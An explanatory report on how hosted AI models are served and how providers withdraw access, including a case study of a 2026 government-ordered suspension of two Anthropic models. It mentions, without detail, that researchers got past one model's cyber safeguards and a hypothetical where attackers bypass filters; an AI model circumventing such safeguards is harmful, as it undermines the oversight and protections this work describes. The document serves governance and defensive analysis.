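# Infrastructure for fast, targeted withdrawal of access to AI models

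## How a hosted AI model is served and what revoking access means

A large AI model is stored as a set of files containing a very long list of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. Some developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Others keep them on computers they own or rent and let people send questions to the model over the internet. A model offered this way is called a hosted model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, both sell access to hosted models.

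Every request passes through machines the company controls, so the company can stop answering. Revocation means withdrawing users' existing access to a model. A full shutdown does this for every user on every product, while a targeted restriction applies only to certain users, regions, capabilities or products and leaves the rest of the service running. Targeting works only if the company's systems can tell one request from another.

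### The path of a request

A request to a hosted model starts in an app, where a person types a question, or in a customer's program, which sends one through a programming interface (API), an agreed format for one program to call another. An endpoint is an address or product through which requests reach the model, such as the app, the API or a cloud company's resale of the model. Claude, for instance, reaches users through Anthropic's own API, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, its account of faults in August and September 2025.

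The request first reaches the network edge, a layer of servers that screens internet traffic. According to Anthropic's *Claude API errors*, an outside firm, Cloudflare, rejects oversized requests to Anthropic's own interface at this layer, before they reach Anthropic's servers. A provider can also check location here, because each request comes with a network address (IP address) that roughly indicates where the sender is. Geofencing means allowing or refusing a service based on where the user appears to be. OpenAI's *Error codes* lists a 403 error for requests from any unsupported country, region or territory.

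The next step is login, where a person signs in to an account or a program attaches an API key, a secret string that identifies the customer. Both companies return a 401 error for requests that use a revoked key. OpenAI also lets customers list the network addresses their keys can be used from, and rejects requests from anywhere else. The customer behind a key is often an organisation. If a school publisher runs a homework app with 50,000 pupils on one key, the model's provider may see only one customer.

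Once a key is validated, the provider checks the account's entitlements, which are records of the models and functions it may use. If the account lacks permission for a request, Anthropic returns a 403 error. A provider can revoke one account's access to one model, without affecting other accounts, by removing that model from the account's record. It can also lower an account's usage limit to slow it down, or set the limit to zero to block it. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of controls at four large providers, reports that limits on Anthropic's interface range from 50 requests a minute in the first customer tier to 4,000 in the fourth. A request over the limit returns a 429 error.

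After these checks, a router chooses a machine to handle the request. Providers run many copies of a heavily used model at once. *Multi-Layer Scheduling for MoE-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the typical arrangement as a global router in front of one or more inference engines, which run the trained model to produce answers. *A Survey of LLM Inference Systems* (Pan and Li, 2025) treats load balancing across such copies as one of the standard jobs of a serving system. A provider can refuse a request at this stage by leaving the router no copy to send it to. If a model has problems, the provider can also roll it back by having the router send its requests to an earlier version.

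Routers can also send requests to the wrong servers. In August 2025, a fault in Anthropic's routing sent 0.8% of requests for its Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for a different job. After a routine change in load balancing, the share reached 16% in the worst hour. Anthropic's routing is "sticky", meaning that follow-up messages tend to go to the same server, so some users repeatedly reached the wrong one. A restriction that consisted of a routing rule could fail in the same way.

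The classifier is the first check that looks at content. It is a smaller AI system that reads requests or answers and flags or blocks certain kinds, such as help with writing malware. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a classifier can stop a request before the model has produced anything or partway through the answer. The refusal comes back with code 200, which means success, and a field giving "refusal" as the reason for stopping. A customer's program that checks only for error codes would treat it as an ordinary reply. Customers can also set up a fallback model, which is an older or weaker model that answers in place of the one that declined.

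The model server comes last. It is the machine that holds a copy of the weights and generates the answer piece by piece. The provider can unload the model or switch off the server. Users often see an answer while the server is still generating it, so an error can arrive after they have read part of it. A refusal at any check before the classifier leaves no partial answer.

None of these checks exists for a model whose weights the developer has published, because anyone with a copy can run it on their own machine. Ansari points out that no shared system even monitors this use. The developer can stop offering the download but cannot recall the copies already made.

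### Four ways to aim a restriction

A targeted restriction can apply to particular users, such as a named account, a class of customers or everyone who has not passed an identity check. It can also apply by region, based on where a request appears to come from, or by capability, based on what the user wants the model to do, such as browse the web or analyse a virus. A restriction by endpoint applies to requests that arrive through a particular product.

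Most reported cases involve restrictions on a system's features or on its use in a particular region, sector or context. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction in sorting press accounts of responses to AI incidents. Its example of a restriction on use is OpenAI's blocking of ChatGPT in Italy after an order from the national data protection authority in 2023. The study used one media article per incident and did not check whether companies did what they announced, so it is better evidence of which kinds of restriction exist than of how well they worked.

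Providers combine these dimensions. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, according to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with strong safeguards and Mythos 5, which has fewer, to a small number of trusted partners, so what the same weights will do depends on both user and capability. A restriction's effect can also vary by endpoint, even if nobody intends it to. Anthropic's apps automatically switch a blocked Fable request to another model, but API customers get only a refusal unless they have configured a fallback.

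Restricting access along any of these dimensions requires a fact about the request that the provider may not have. A full shutdown requires no such fact, so it remains available when targeting fails. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) recounts that in June 2026 the government ordered the company to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company disabled both models for all customers and kept its other models running.

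### Five kinds of deployment correction

A deployment correction is any change a developer makes after release to limit harm from a model. The term comes from *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. The paper places these measures in a four-stage process, from preparation to recovery, and sorts them into five categories. The right-hand column below shows where each category falls on the path of a request.

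| Category | Examples | Where it acts |
|---|---|---|
| User-based restrictions | Blocking individuals or groups; keeping access only for an approved list | Network edge, login, entitlement check |
| Access frequency limits | Caps on prompts, automated calls, end users or applications | Usage limits |
| Capability or feature restrictions | Filtering answers; shortening the text a model can handle at once; barring customers from training it further | Classifier, entitlement check, model server |
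| Use case restrictions | Banning high-stakes applications; limiting the outside tools a model can operate | Contract terms, then entitlement check |
| Shutdown | Taking the model off the market; cutting power; destroying it; forbidding re-release until an independent review | The whole path |

The categories only partly match the four dimensions. Region has no row of its own because O'Brien and colleagues count blocks on network addresses as restrictions on users, and endpoint hardly appears. Frequency is a matter of degree and can apply along any dimension. For example, a provider might slow down one customer or one country. Use case restrictions differ from the others because they depend on knowing what customers do. A provider cannot enforce a policy against running the model inside self-driving cars, for instance, until it learns which customers build them, and O'Brien and colleagues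 note that such a ban requires know-your-customer procedures.

O'Brien and colleagues argue for a graduated set of restrictions, even though shutdown is simpler and leaves fewer gaps, because customers build products on the model. Dependence on the model deepens as more customers do this and as the uses become more sensitive. A sudden shutdown can break those products and drive customers to a competitor, and in some industries it could lead to deaths, so a company has reason to hesitate. Restricting a single function or a small group of users does less damage, which makes it easier for the company to act early, as a precaution, on evidence that would not justify switching everything off.

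The reasoning is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The paper cites two early shutdowns, of Microsoft's chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta's science model Galactica after three days, and notes that neither had been available long enough for much to depend on it. These cases are consistent with the argument but don't test it, because neither company held back. A graduated set of options helps when the provider can isolate the danger, but in one of the paper's hypothetical scenarios it can't. Attackers have found a way around a model's filters, and the company considers keeping access for approved customers only. It removes the model entirely because the attackers could break into the approved accounts.

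In 2024, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* still listed the feasibility of all five categories as an open question. It also added scientists to the list of dependent users, because they cannot repeat an experiment on a model that no longer runs. By September 2026, Ansari had found region controls and usage limits in production at Amazon, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and at least partial procedures at all four for throttling, suspending or retiring access. Ansari's rating records whether a commercial mechanism exists, but does not measure how fast it works or how many people it misses.

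### Measuring a restriction

Two ratios describe how precisely a restriction is targeted. Leakage is the share of the targeted group that keeps access afterwards. Collateral loss is the share of everyone else that loses access because of the restriction. A perfectly executed full shutdown has a leakage of zero and a collateral loss of 100%, and doing nothing gives the reverse. For restrictions on a capability, counting requests makes more sense than counting people.

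Reducing leakage tends to increase collateral loss. After the June 2026 suspension, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks one reported method of getting past its safeguards in over 99% of cases, which puts leakage for that method below 1%. The classifier also raised more false alarms on routine coding and debugging, but the company did not publish a figure for those. Geofencing causes collateral loss as well. According to OpenAI's help page *I'm traveling to a different country and I can't access ChatGPT*, travellers may have trouble logging in from unsupported countries, and people in supported countries sometimes see the same error. A blocked traveller counts as collateral loss if the restriction was meant to exclude the territory's residents, but not if it was meant to keep the service out of the territory.

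Reversibility is how quickly and completely a provider can restore access. A provider can easily restore an entitlement but can't undo the destruction of the weights. The reversibility of some measures in between is less obvious. For example, once Anthropic's automatic system moves a conversation to a fallback model, the conversation stays there for about an hour. A conversation moved by mistake could therefore stay with the weaker model for a while after Anthropic corrects the classifier.

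The fourth measure is time to effect, the sum of four delays:

time to effect = detection + decision + propagation + finishing work in progress

Detection time is the time from the first harm until someone at the provider notices it, and decision time is the time from then until the instruction to restrict access. When the instruction is a government order, detection has happened elsewhere, and the provider's response time starts with the order. Propagation time is the time from issuing a restriction until every server applies it. Providers can shorten it with feature flags, which are settings that turn a function on or off in running software without anyone installing new code. Work in progress is whatever started before the restriction and continues under the old rules. OpenAI lets one type of connection stay open for 60 minutes, so if access were checked only when a connection opened,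 a barred user could keep it for up to an hour.

The 2025 faults give a rough idea of real delays, though for a repair rather than a revocation. Anthropic's routing error began on August 5, and the company opened an investigation only in late August. It deployed a fix on September 4, completed the rollout to its own platforms and Google's by September 16, and was still rolling it out on Amazon's when it published its account. Changing a setting should be much quicker than repairing code, but the repair shows that a change to one model can reach different companies' platforms on different dates.

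In a hypothetical case, a criminal group with 400 accounts starts using a hosted model's web-browsing tool at 08:00 to break into customer portals. Automated monitoring raises an alarm at 10:30, so detection takes 150 minutes. At 11:15, after 45 minutes of checking, the engineer on duty orders browsing switched off for all free accounts. The last server receives the new setting at 11:21, so propagation takes 6 minutes. Browsing sessions already under way may continue for another 30 minutes, and the last one ends at 11:51. Time to effect is the sum of these delays, 150 + 45 + 6 + 30 = 231 minutes.

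Of the group's 400 accounts, 20 were paid accounts and keep the browsing tool, a leakage of 5%. The provider also has 2 million innocent users, and the 1.2 million on free accounts (60%) lose browsing but keep the rest of the model. Halving the propagation time would have saved 3 minutes, while halving the detection time would have saved 75 minutes. Ending open sessions immediately would have saved 30 minutes, but it would have interrupted the work of every free user who was browsing.

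## The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

The US Commerce Department issued the order that led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order targeted foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to identify them, and the public had no access to Fable 5 for 19 days.

### From release to return

Anthropic released the models on Tuesday, June 9, with Mythos 5 going to partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. US officials had helped test Fable 5's safeguards beforehand, but it is less clear whether they also approved the release. A person close to Anthropic said officials had approved it, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). A source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) said only that Anthropic had announced its plans several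 times and the government had not objected.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and resells its models, then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Amazon took the finding to administration officials on the evening of Thursday, June 11, and at least five other companies called officials that night or the next morning. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, spoke to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. According to Fortune (2026), Jassy stressed that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all the leading models.

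Officials spent hours on Friday, June 12, trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1pm Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat but giving no details. Anthropic kept them running. At 5:21pm it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, and by about 10pm users had lost access to Fable 5.

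About four hours and forty minutes passed between the order and the models being switched off. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was talking to the administration for part of that time, so the technical work probably took less. Anthropic has not published how long it took.

Two weeks of almost daily talks followed. On June 26, Lutnick lifted the restriction on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations. The list included more than 100 US institutions, among them major companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Fable 5 stayed restricted until June 30, when Lutnick withdrew the restrictions on both models. Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 in its own apps and API on July 1, with a retrained classifier. Customers who used the model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait longer, and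 Anthropic promised only to restore their access "as quickly as possible".

The withdrawal of the licence requirement came with conditions. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by a law firm that had represented a customer suing over the order, lists three commitments by Anthropic in the June 30 letter: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for releasing models, and to report malicious activity. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the requirement if Anthropic broke these commitments or if circumstances changed.

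### How a service on US servers became an export

Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to obtain a licence before any export, re-export or transfer of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The letter did not mention switching anything off. Anthropic could apply for licences through a government website, but the requirement took effect at once and carried criminal and civil penalties.

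Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, uses such letters to tell a single company privately that certain exports now need a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that BIS has sent them fairly regularly to sellers of chips and chipmaking equipment, usually about particular customers in China. BIS can issue the letters quickly because they need no public rulemaking. S&P Global (2026) reported that the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that the letters do not need the formal sign-off from other departments that a licence application does.

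The letter gave two legal grounds, which the law firm Mayer Brown sets out in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a separate regulation that lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries of concern, such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these grounds to impose a worldwide requirement on every foreign person, whatever their purpose.

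Neither ground explains how answering a question typed into a website could be an export. That depends on the US "deemed export" rule, under which releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. If an engineer from India reads controlled source code in a California office, the law treats the code as having gone to India. The rule applies to Fable 5 only if the model itself is controlled technology and letting someone use it "releases" it. In that case, answering a foreign user is an export even though the weights never leave the server.

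Both premises were new. Mayer Brown points to three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which held that remote access to software in the cloud is not an export unless technology or source code is transferred. Companies had relied on these opinions for years. In January 2026 the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests legislators thought the government lacked this power.

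Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, examines narrower readings in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). A control on the model weights would fit the existing rules best, but it would hardly affect ordinary users, who never receive the weights. It would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, possibly including the people needed to repair the safeguards. Alternatively, Commerce could treat dangerous answers, such as those that help someone carry out a cyberattack, as controlled technology. That would justify blocking those answers, but it would justify blocking every foreign user only if Anthropic's filters could not stop the answers. The two sides disagreed about whether the filters could.

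Commerce might also argue that users can extract a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training a rival model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak. The rules on deemed exports already exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a determined engineer can reconstruct something like the source code from it. If that possibility does not make sharing object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make access to a hosted model one.

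No court ruled on whether the service was an export. Legion LegalTech, a US company that used Fable 5, sued on June 23 but dropped the case after access returned. In practice, the service counted as an export because Commerce treated it as one and Anthropic did not risk the penalties to test that interpretation.

### Leakage, collateral loss and the effects on customers

Like any full shutdown, the suspension had no leakage and a collateral loss of 100%. Under the letter's wording, that loss consisted of every US citizen and permanent resident using the models inside the country. Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people, but it has not said how many of them the order did not cover. Those people could still use Opus 4.8, an older and less capable Claude model.

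The collateral figure depends on whom the government wanted to stop, and its own statements point to different groups.

| Intended target | Leakage | Collateral loss |
|---|---|---|
| Military-intelligence users in countries of concern (the legal ground) | 0% | All other users, including those in allied countries |
| Foreign persons, and anyone outside the United States (the letter's wording) | 0% | All citizens and permanent residents using the models inside the country |
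| Everyone (Lutnick's reported remark) | 0% | None |

The remark in the last row comes from a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's newsletter post *The Once And Future Fable #3*. Amodei reportedly told Lutnick on the Friday evening that the restriction meant Anthropic could not keep the model available, and Lutnick replied, "That's the point." If the report is accurate, the full shutdown was intended, and better targeting would have defeated the order's purpose. The problem with the first row is that Anthropic was already blocking access from adversary countries, so the order could add protection there only against users who had evaded those blocks.

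Legion, a US business, employs developers who work remotely from Canada, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, and it told the court that each day of the suspension disrupted its product and operations. A perfectly targeted restriction would still have affected Legion, because the order covered its Canadian developers. Its US staff also lost access, although the order did not cover them.

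In a post quoted by CXM (2026), the British MP Alistair Carns wrote that researchers in the United Kingdom had been studying the model, companies had been testing it and hospitals had been piloting it. Carns did not give numbers, and few hospitals can have depended on the model after three days of general availability. Companies with Mythos 5 may have lost more, since they had it specifically to find weaknesses in software. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, said that many had been using the limited preview to find vulnerabilities and test their defences.

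Customers' contracts often did not help them. Spencer Fane points out that an 18-day suspension, counting to the day the controls ended, is longer than the brief outages for which suppliers normally pay credits, but may be too short to let a customer terminate. Companies whose software automatically adopted the newest model were also exposed. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised customers to search their systems for anything that still called either model.

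Some effects of the suspension continued after it ended. Fortune (2026) reported after the models' return that many more US companies were discussing open models, which they can run themselves and no provider can switch off. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reported that Anthropic later warned investors that government actions could reduce its revenue and damage its reputation. These are signs of lost confidence, but they don't measure the losses, and there is no public total for what the 19 days cost customers.

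### Three ways the response could have been narrower

**Verified nationality.** The R Street Institute, a think tank, notes that Anthropic grants access based on details such as email and network addresses, which do not establish citizenship. With verified records of nationality, the company could have kept serving many individual subscribers, because the letter required no licence for a US person inside the United States.

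Checking passports would not have been enough to comply with the letter, because Anthropic would also have needed to know each user's immigration status and, if access is an export, their current location. "Foreign person" excludes lawful permanent residents, so a French citizen with a US green card could keep access. The letter also covered exports to any destination, so if access is an export, an American using Fable 5 on holiday in Spain would need a licence.

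Business customers are harder to screen. Suppose a US bank's internal assistant sends questions from 10,000 employees through one API key, and 800 of those employees are foreign persons. Anthropic can verify that the bank is American but still not know which employee sent a question. The bank would have to exclude the 800 employees itself, and Anthropic would have to trust that it had done so.

The published wording allows for no error rate, so each foreign person wrongly admitted could have been a violation. If 10 million foreign users had tried to get in and a check had wrongly admitted one in a thousand, 10,000 people would have kept access. A company facing criminal penalties could reasonably prefer an error rate of zero, even though 0.1% would be excellent by most standards.

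Mythos 5 already had an allowlist of known US organisations, since Anthropic had given access only to selected partners. Anthropic still suspended the model. The allowlist was not enough to comply with the order, which also barred those organisations' foreign employees.

The June 26 letter removed that obstacle. It exempted the listed organisations "and their foreign national employees", as well as Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic then began restoring the listed organisations' access. It had been technically able to serve a closed list since the release, so for Mythos 5 the main change was the government's wording. If the first letter had contained the same exemption, these organisations might have avoided the two-week gap, although Commerce says it used the time to assess the risks.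 An allowlist would have done little for Fable 5, because a hundred organisations are a tiny part of its user base.

With a few days' notice before the order took effect, Anthropic could have asked business customers to certify which employees were US persons, and those customers could have moved other work to another model. The company probably could not have verified the general public in that time. Everyone the order targeted would also have kept access until the delay ended. One official said that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own systems, perhaps within weeks, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). On that view, blocking access mattered most in the first days.

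It would have been better to shut the models down at once and readmit US persons as Anthropic verified them, which the letter's wording allowed. But Anthropic had no verification system ready, and two and a half weeks is a short time to build one for a mass-market product. Even a ready system might not have satisfied the administration, given Lutnick's reported remark. Officials also refused a British request to exempt the United Kingdom's citizens and companies, which suggests that they did not want a more targeted restriction at that stage.

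### The dispute over the order's merits

In the letter, the government formally cited the risk that military-intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would use the models. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump and formerly the administration's AI czar, gave a more specific account, which Rozenshtein summarises. According to Sacks, a trusted partner had shown that users could get past Fable 5's safeguards, with results he compared to a working cyber weapon. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, Amodei refused, and officials reluctantly turned to export controls. Kessler later told Congress that the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call, and that Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) carries out such assessments.

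The concern had some basis in the underlying model's abilities. Kahn (2026) notes in *‘Fix this code’* that Mythos was the first model to complete both simulated networks that the UK AI Security Institute uses to test hacking ability. A general failure of Fable 5's safeguards would have given the public access to that ability.

Anthropic replied that Amazon had found no such thing. The company ran the same tasks on other models and reported that several less capable ones, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also produced code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw, but every model Anthropic tested, including its small model Haiku 4.5, could do the same.

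Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an interest in the result. It also chose the outside expert who reviewed Amazon's report, Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security. She concluded that the behaviour was ordinary defensive work and that the government's response was disproportionate. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking for the controls to end. They accepted that Mythos-class models are good at finding and exploiting flaws but denied that these models are unique in this. Most of the signatories had presumably not seen Amazon's report, so their letter is better evidence about AI hacking tools in general than about this finding.

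The replications show that Amazon's demonstration gave an attacker little that was new, but they don't show whether the same method would have given access to something worse. Thezvi, who thinks the order was a mistake, proposes testing this by seeing whether someone can use the reported method to exploit, through Fable 5, a real, unrepaired flaw that Mythos can exploit and weaker models cannot. Anthropic says the method exposed no ability unique to Mythos, but neither side's public statements include a result from such a test.

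Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic's account is right, it counts against the government, because CAISI, which Kessler named as the home of the government's assessments, thought well of the safeguards that had supposedly failed. Lutnick's June 30 statement referred to the risks "now presented" by the models, and Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reported that it was unclear which changes had persuaded officials.

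The case for restricting Mythos 5 is weaker still. Its partners already had access to it with fewer safeguards by design, so a way around Fable 5's safeguards gave them nothing new. Semafor reported a separate concern that one partner, apparently a South Korean telecoms company, was too close to China. That would be a reason to remove only that partner from the list. On the public evidence, the order was much broader than the finding that prompted it, though the government may have had evidence it did not release. In a June 18 letter, four House members from both parties asked Lutnick for the technical evaluations behind the decision and asked whether other models had the same capability (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

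Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law. Its own conduct on June 12 is also open to criticism. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. Thezvi agrees that the company should have taken Fable 5 down while it argued its case. A voluntary pause would also have cut off users, but it would not have legally barred foreign staff and customers, and Anthropic would have had more say over whom to readmit first.

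## Restricting access by type of user

A provider can cut off a category of users only if it has a record of who belongs to it. Anthropic had no records of nationality in June 2026 and could not have collected them in the few hours it had. The same problem applies to age, employer or any other attribute. Software can block a million accounts in seconds if they are already labelled correctly, but labelling them takes weeks or months because people have to find their documents and someone has to check them.

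### Records a provider needs before an emergency

Each attribute rests on different evidence, and the evidence goes out of date at a different rate.

| Attribute | Typical evidence | When the record goes out of date |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Identity document, or an estimate from a face or from behaviour | When a minor turns 18 |
| Nationality | Passport | Rarely, though some people hold two |
| Employer | Work email address, or the employer's staff directory | When someone changes jobs |
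| Company ownership | Company registers, or the customer's own declaration | After any large sale of shares |
| Professional vetting | An application and proof of the person's role | When the role or the authorisation ends |

Many accounts will have no record of the user's type. Suppose a provider has checked the ages of 3 million of its 10 million users and now has to remove minors. If it leaves the unchecked accounts alone, and minors are equally common among checked and unchecked users, 70% of minors keep access. Blocking the unchecked accounts would remove all the minors, but also 70% of adults. In practice, more than 70% of minors would probably keep access if the unchecked accounts were left alone, since minors have a reason to avoid the check.

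Anthropic has begun checking some users' identities. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, an outside firm called Persona asks for a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card, and sometimes a live selfie. The process usually takes less than five minutes. According to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026), a new privacy policy covering these checks took effect on July 8, 2026, and a spokesperson said it applied to a small subset of users whose accounts the company had flagged but not banned. Checks on that scale can settle doubts about individual accounts but would not let the company sort all its users by nationality.

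A check done for one restriction may not provide the information needed for another. A provider that keeps only the result "over 18" and deletes the document protects its users' privacy, but it has to check all of them again if a government later asks about citizenship. Reusing stored documents raises a different problem, because users may have shared them for another purpose. Anthropic tells users that it uses verification data only to confirm who they are, though it also mentions meeting its legal obligations. A user who showed a passport to appeal against a ban might not expect the company to use it later to carry out a nationality order.

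### Why a business account hides the people behind it

The provider knows who pays for a business account, but what it knows about individual users depends on how they reach the model. If employees sign in to an app through their employer's own login system (single sign-on), the provider may receive each person's name and work email address. If the employer has built its own software on the API, the provider sees only the company's key, and blocking that key cuts off everyone who uses the software.

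Providers can therefore ask customers to sort their own users. OpenAI already relies on customers in a similar way for account security, letting organisations in its programme for security professionals attest that their login system resists phishing (tricking people into giving away their login details), according to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). A similar attestation could cover users' age or nationality. It would be only as reliable as the customer's records, and the provider would need some way to audit them.

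The customer's software could also attach to each request a code unique to the end user who made it. The provider could then block one abusive person without blocking the whole company. To block a category of users, the provider would need each code to come with an attribute, such as "adult", that the customer has checked. A bank can check its employees' attributes because it knows who they are, but a shop whose chatbot answers anonymous visitors cannot.

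### Permission checks on every request

To act on these labels, the provider stores entitlements in a database that other parts of the service check. Google runs a very large system of this kind, which controls who can see what in Drive, Photos, YouTube and other services. *Zanzibar*, by Pang, Cáceres and colleagues, describes how it works.

Each record in Zanzibar has the form "user U has relation R to object O". The user can also be a group, and groups can contain other groups. Rules can also subtract one group from another, for example "all paying customers except those under 18". An AI company could use the same design to record that members of the group "vetted defenders" may use a certain model. When a user sends a request, the system searches for a chain of records that connects the user to the model. If the group already exists, the company can withdraw access from every member in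 an emergency by deleting the one record that links the group to the model, without editing individual accounts.

Checking every request in this way is practical. During a week in December 2018, Google's system handled up to 4.2 million checks a second. Even at the busiest times, it answered half of the routine checks within about 3 milliseconds and 99.9% within 93. A language model often takes several seconds to write an answer, so users would not notice the extra time.

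The records used to check a user's access can be slightly out of date. Google keeps copies in more than 30 places and normally answers from a nearby one, which may be a few seconds behind. A service can require that a check reflect a particular change, such as a user's removal from a group. If the change is less than about ten seconds old, the system often has to contact a distant data centre, which is slower. A delay of a few seconds in applying a restriction would rarely matter for an AI model, so a provider could usually accept it.

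Reliability matters more, because if the permission system fails, the service must either refuse everyone or let in people whose access the provider has revoked. Pang and colleagues report availability above 99.999% over three years, or less than two minutes of worldwide downtime a quarter. A smaller company may not match that. During a failure, it could refuse all access to its most dangerous model and let its ordinary models run on the last known permissions.

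### How long a login outlasts a revocation

Many services check access without consulting a central record on every request. When a user signs in, the login system issues an access token, a signed statement of who the user is and when the token expires. A server can check the signature and expiry time by itself, which is fast, but the token can still work after the company closes the account. An API key usually has to be looked up, so deleting its record stops the key at the next lookup unless a server has kept a copy of the old result.

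Microsoft's business login system, Entra ID, illustrates the resulting delays. Its access tokens last an hour by default, according to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation*. When one expires, the user's app obtains another by presenting a longer-lived refresh token. An administrator who suspects a break-in can disable the account and cancel its refresh tokens, but an access token the attacker already holds may keep working for up to 90 minutes, as Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026) explains.

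Suppose an AI provider issues access tokens that last 60 minutes, checks permissions only when users renew them, and revokes a group's access at 14:00. A user who renewed at 13:59 keeps access until 14:59, while one whose token expires at 14:01 loses it then. If renewals are evenly spread, users keep access for an average of 30 minutes after the revocation, and 60 at most. Of 10,000 members of the group who were signed in at 14:00, 7,500 still have access at 14:15 and 2,500 at 14:45.

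Shorter token lifetimes reduce the delay in proportion. With 5-minute tokens, the average delay is two and a half minutes, but there are 12 times as many renewals. Six million signed-in users would generate 20,000 renewals a second, which is well within what Google's system handles. The harder problem is that a ten-minute login fault would sign everybody out. Microsoft tried shorter lifetimes and found that they made its services less reliable and more annoying to use without eliminating the risk.

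A revocation list avoids frequent renewals. The login system publishes a list of cancelled tokens, and every server checks it before accepting a token. The system can remove an entry once the token would have expired anyway, so the list stays short when the provider bans a few hundred accounts. To block a category of millions of users, the provider would do better to publish one rule, such as "reject every token marked under 18", which works only if the tokens carry that mark.

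In Microsoft's continuous access evaluation, the login service, Entra ID, tells other services about important events. If an administrator disables an account, for example, Entra ID notifies the email service, which then rejects the user's token even though it has not expired. The user's app asks Entra ID for a new token and is refused. Microsoft aims for this to happen in near real time but warns that it can take up to 15 minutes. Because services no longer depend on expiry to end access, tokens in these sessions can last up to 28 hours. Office 365 IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) cautions that longer lifetimes aren't necessarily good. If a notice never reached a service, a user whose account had been disabled might keep access for more than a day.

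The 15-minute figure applies to events affecting a single account, such as disabling it or changing its password. Changes to group membership or to an access policy can take up to a day, although Microsoft has reduced the delay to two hours for some policy updates. This delay is a serious weakness when restricting a category of user, because the natural way to do that is to change a group or a policy. Microsoft's workaround is to cancel each affected user's sessions individually. None of the faster handling applies to guest accounts.

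| Method | Longest delay | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| 60-minute tokens, checked at renewal | 60 minutes | Slow |
| 5-minute tokens, checked at renewal | 5 minutes | A short login fault signs everyone out |
| Revocation list that servers fetch every minute | About 1 minute | Every server has to fetch and consult it |
| Continuous access evaluation at Microsoft | 15 minutes for a disabled account, up to a day for a group change | Apps and services must support it |
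| Permission check on every request | Usually seconds | Needs a permission system that almost never fails |

For a hosted AI model, the last method, checking permission on every request, looks best. Producing an answer takes far more computation than checking a permission, so skipping the check would save little. The token would only identify the user, and the service would use the entitlement record to decide what they may do. This also works for AI agents, which may spend hours on one task but send many separate requests along the way, so an agent whose owner loses access would stop at its next request.

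### Vetted access for security work

OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict their most permissive cybersecurity tools to people and organisations they have vetted. Users they have not vetted get the ordinary service, so the providers need evidence only about those who ask for the more permissive tools.

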